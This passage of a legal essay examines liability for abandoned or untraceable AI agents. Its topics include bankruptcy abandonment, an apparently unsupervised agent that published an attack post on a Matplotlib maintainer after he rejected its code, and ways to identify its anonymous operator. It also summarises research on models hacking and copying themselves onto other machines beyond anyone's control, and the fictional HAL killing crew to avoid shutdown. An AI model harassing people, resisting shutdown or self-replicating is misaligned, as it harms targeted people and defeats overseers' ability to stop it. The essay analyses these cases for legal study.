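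Trustees can avoid these duties by abandoning property that is worthless or costs too much to keep. The main limit is *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, went bankrupt with about 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at a site in New York. The trustee couldn't sell the site, so he abandoned it, dismissed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million to make it safe. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee can't abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A footnote limited the exception to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm".

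The wholesaler's purchasing agent wouldn't qualify, because ordering unwanted kettles doesn't endanger anyone. The argument is much stronger for an agent that operates loading-bay doors with the safety sensor switched off, because leaving it running after dismissing the employee who watched it looks a lot like dismissing the guards at the oil site. An agent that was breaking into other companies' computers would be harder to classify, because it might cause only financial damage or it might shut down a hospital.

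The exception also depends on a law that the abandonment would break. No state appears to require anyone to switch off an abandoned AI agent, so a claimant would need an existing rule, perhaps on workplace machinery. Lower courts have also read *Midlantic* narrowly. In 1988 the Fourth Circuit let a bankrupt fertiliser company abandon a plant that breached environmental law, because the danger wasn't immediate and the estate had no free money to clean it up. Lack of money would be a weak excuse for abandoning an agent, though, because cancelling a credential costs almost nothing once the trustee knows it exists.

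The host can't always stop a bankrupt customer's agent on its own initiative. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most actions against the debtor's property, and a service contract usually can't end just because the customer went bankrupt. A developer that cancels the agent might break these rules, so it should first ask the trustee to stop the agent or ask the court for permission.

### An agent whose operator nobody could identify

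In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account was used by an AI agent, and nobody knew whose agent it was. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, reports that the account seemed to run on the open-source agent software OpenClaw and replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

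Shambaugh described the account's public activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that software was acting without supervision, but the activity couldn't show what instructions a person had given beforehand. He asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

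The operator then came forward anonymously. According to a later post on The Shamblog, the operator said the agent was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and that they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it went online. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

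Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post with little involvement from its operator, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it without an agent. The operator would be the natural defendant in all three cases, but the claim would differ. American defamation law requires some fault by the defendant, which is easy to show if the operator ordered the attack. A claimant suing an operator who never read the post would rely on the careless set-up and on the six days afterwards.

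### How a claimant can look for a name

Shambaugh had an anonymous confession, which isn't enough to serve court papers on anyone. In the United States, a claimant in his position can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know who Doe is. In England, a court can order anyone mixed up in a wrong, however innocently, to disclose who committed it (*Norwich Pharmacal Co v Customs and Excise Commissioners*, 1974).

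The search for an unknown principal usually goes from one company to the next. The website that published the agent's post may have an email address and the internet addresses from which someone logged in. The email provider or cloud host may have a name and a payment card. The card company can identify the bank, which has checked its customer's identity. Companies that sell access to AI models also keep billing records, so an operator who uses several of them has left a name or card number in more places. American privacy law bars these companies from giving a private claimant the text of a customer's messages, but it lets them hand over account records.

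Courts also protect anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to unmask a blogger who had criticised a town councillor, and required claimants to first produce enough evidence to survive summary judgment. An operator who says they neither wrote nor read their agent's post has a weaker claim to that protection, since it exists for people who want to say something.

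Delay is often the bigger problem, because in many states a defamation claim expires after a year, and most federal courts don't let a claimant replace "John Doe" with a real name after the deadline. Records can also disappear in the meantime. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the Matplotlib operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which would destroy the agent's files but not necessarily the host's billing records. A claimant should therefore write immediately to every company that may hold records and ask it to preserve them.

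The search for an unknown principal fails wherever no company has checked who its customer was, so the usual ways around registration, such as cryptocurrency, foreign hosts and home computers, also defeat a subpoena. Even a successful search may lead only to an account holder. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Hardly anyone will pay a lawyer to send five subpoenas over a loss of a few hundred dollars.

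### Property rules for AI that nobody owns

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) argues that existing liability rules work well enough while people's part in a machine's decisions is evident, but he doubts that they will work for fully autonomous machines. His example is HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew after learning that two of them may shut it down. By the reasoning of the frolic rule, which Yao later applied to AI agents, HAL had stopped being anyone's agent before it began killing.

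HAL's makers were still around, however, and HAL had departed from its instructions. Vladeck's argument, like Yao's category of drift, therefore fits runaway software better than abandoned software, and it doesn't identify anyone to take charge of either.

Fagan suggests that old property rules could settle who answers for an agent whose owner is unknown. He imagines an automated newsletter that collects news stories, emails them to subscribers, takes their payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner were lost, it would keep publishing and nobody would know whom to tax.

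For AI that people can trace, Fagan would use accession, the rule that gives the owner of one thing whatever is closely connected to it, so a cow's owner also owns her calf. In his example, a company called Parent creates software to find gaps between existing patents. The software then sets up a second business, without being told to, that uses Parent's discoveries to sell a medical program. Fagan would give the second business to Parent because it depends on what Parent made and because Parent would invest less in such software if it couldn't keep the results. He adds that the law could also make Parent strictly liable for what the second business does.

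When nobody can trace an AI, Fagan would decide who owns it by where it runs. If it sits on a firm's private server that outsiders can't reach, it probably came from within the firm, so the firm should own it. If it runs on a large public cloud, he would use the rule of first possession, because the cloud company did nothing to attract the software and has no particular reason to put it to use. Under that rule, which gives a wild animal to whoever catches it, the first person to gain decrypted access would own the AI.

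Fagan compares such AI to lost property. A banknote on a restaurant floor goes to the finder, but the restaurant has to look after a forgotten wallet, because its owner may remember where it is and come back. An AI that its creator can't trace is like the banknote, because the creator can't come back for it. He also cites *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), in which the owner of an escaped sea lion lost it to the man who caught it. Where catching the AI costs more than it's worth, he proposes that governments or charities pay bounties. He opposes making the government the automatic owner, since it would have no control until someone secured the software, and its claim would discourage everyone else from trying.

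Breaking into someone else's cloud account to catch an agent is a crime and usually breaches the host's terms, and Fagan accepts that both the law and the terms would have to change. Two people might also catch different copies of the same agent, which can't happen with a sea lion.

The analogy also overstates how many agents are ownerless. A dead trader's software and wallet pass to her heirs or, if she has none, to the state. Fagan thinks anyone could take AI that nobody can trace back to a dissolved company. But a Delaware court can appoint a receiver for a dissolved company's undistributed property, and in England that property passes automatically to the Crown, which can disclaim it. Fagan opposes making the government the default owner, and his objection has some force in England because the Crown could own an agent's wallet without having the key. First possession is most useful when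 the operator is unknown, and even then a finder's claim ordinarily gives way if the true owner turns up.

### Whether the new keeper inherits the old liabilities

Fagan wants an owner who can bear liabilities and pay taxes, but he doesn't say whether the person who takes over an agent must pay for what it did before. Under ordinary law, they mostly wouldn't have to. Debts belong to the person who incurred them, and someone who finds an abandoned van doesn't owe compensation for its last crash. The new keeper would answer for later orders and harm, just as the buyer of a business answers for what its agent does after the sale.

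A finder who takes the benefits of an agent's earlier deals can also take on the obligations. If the finder of the wholesaler's agent collects a shop's payment for kettles the agent promised to deliver, the finder can't sensibly refuse to deliver them. Money in the agent's wallet may belong to the previous owner or to that owner's heirs or creditors, and a finder who spends it could have to repay them.

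Maritime law shows how the law could protect earlier victims without deterring new keepers. A private buyer can lose a ship over a collision that happened under the previous owner, but a buyer at a court sale takes it free of such claims. A court that seized an abandoned agent's wallet to pay its victims could similarly free the new keeper from the old debts, though that would need legislation in most places.

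Someone who takes control of an agent only to switch it off should face the least liability. A host that stops an abandoned agent hasn't adopted it, and should answer only for carelessness in stopping it, such as deleting logs that a victim needs.

### Copies on other people's machines

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed in laboratory tests that AI models can copy themselves to other machines without human help. Zhou and Freeman (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026) think small models may be only months away from doing so on cheap household devices. Cancelling a credential wouldn't stop such a copy, because it carries what it needs to run and doesn't depend on an account with a developer or host. Nobody would have registered the copy to an owner either, so somebody would have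 to find and disable each one separately.

Fagan's rule for private servers would give such a copy to the owner of the machine it was running on. That makes sense as a power to switch the copy off, but making the owner liable would be unfair to a householder whose television box had been running the software without their knowledge. The better defendant is whoever released the first copy, and finding that person means following the same trail of accounts and payments, starting from the owner's machine.
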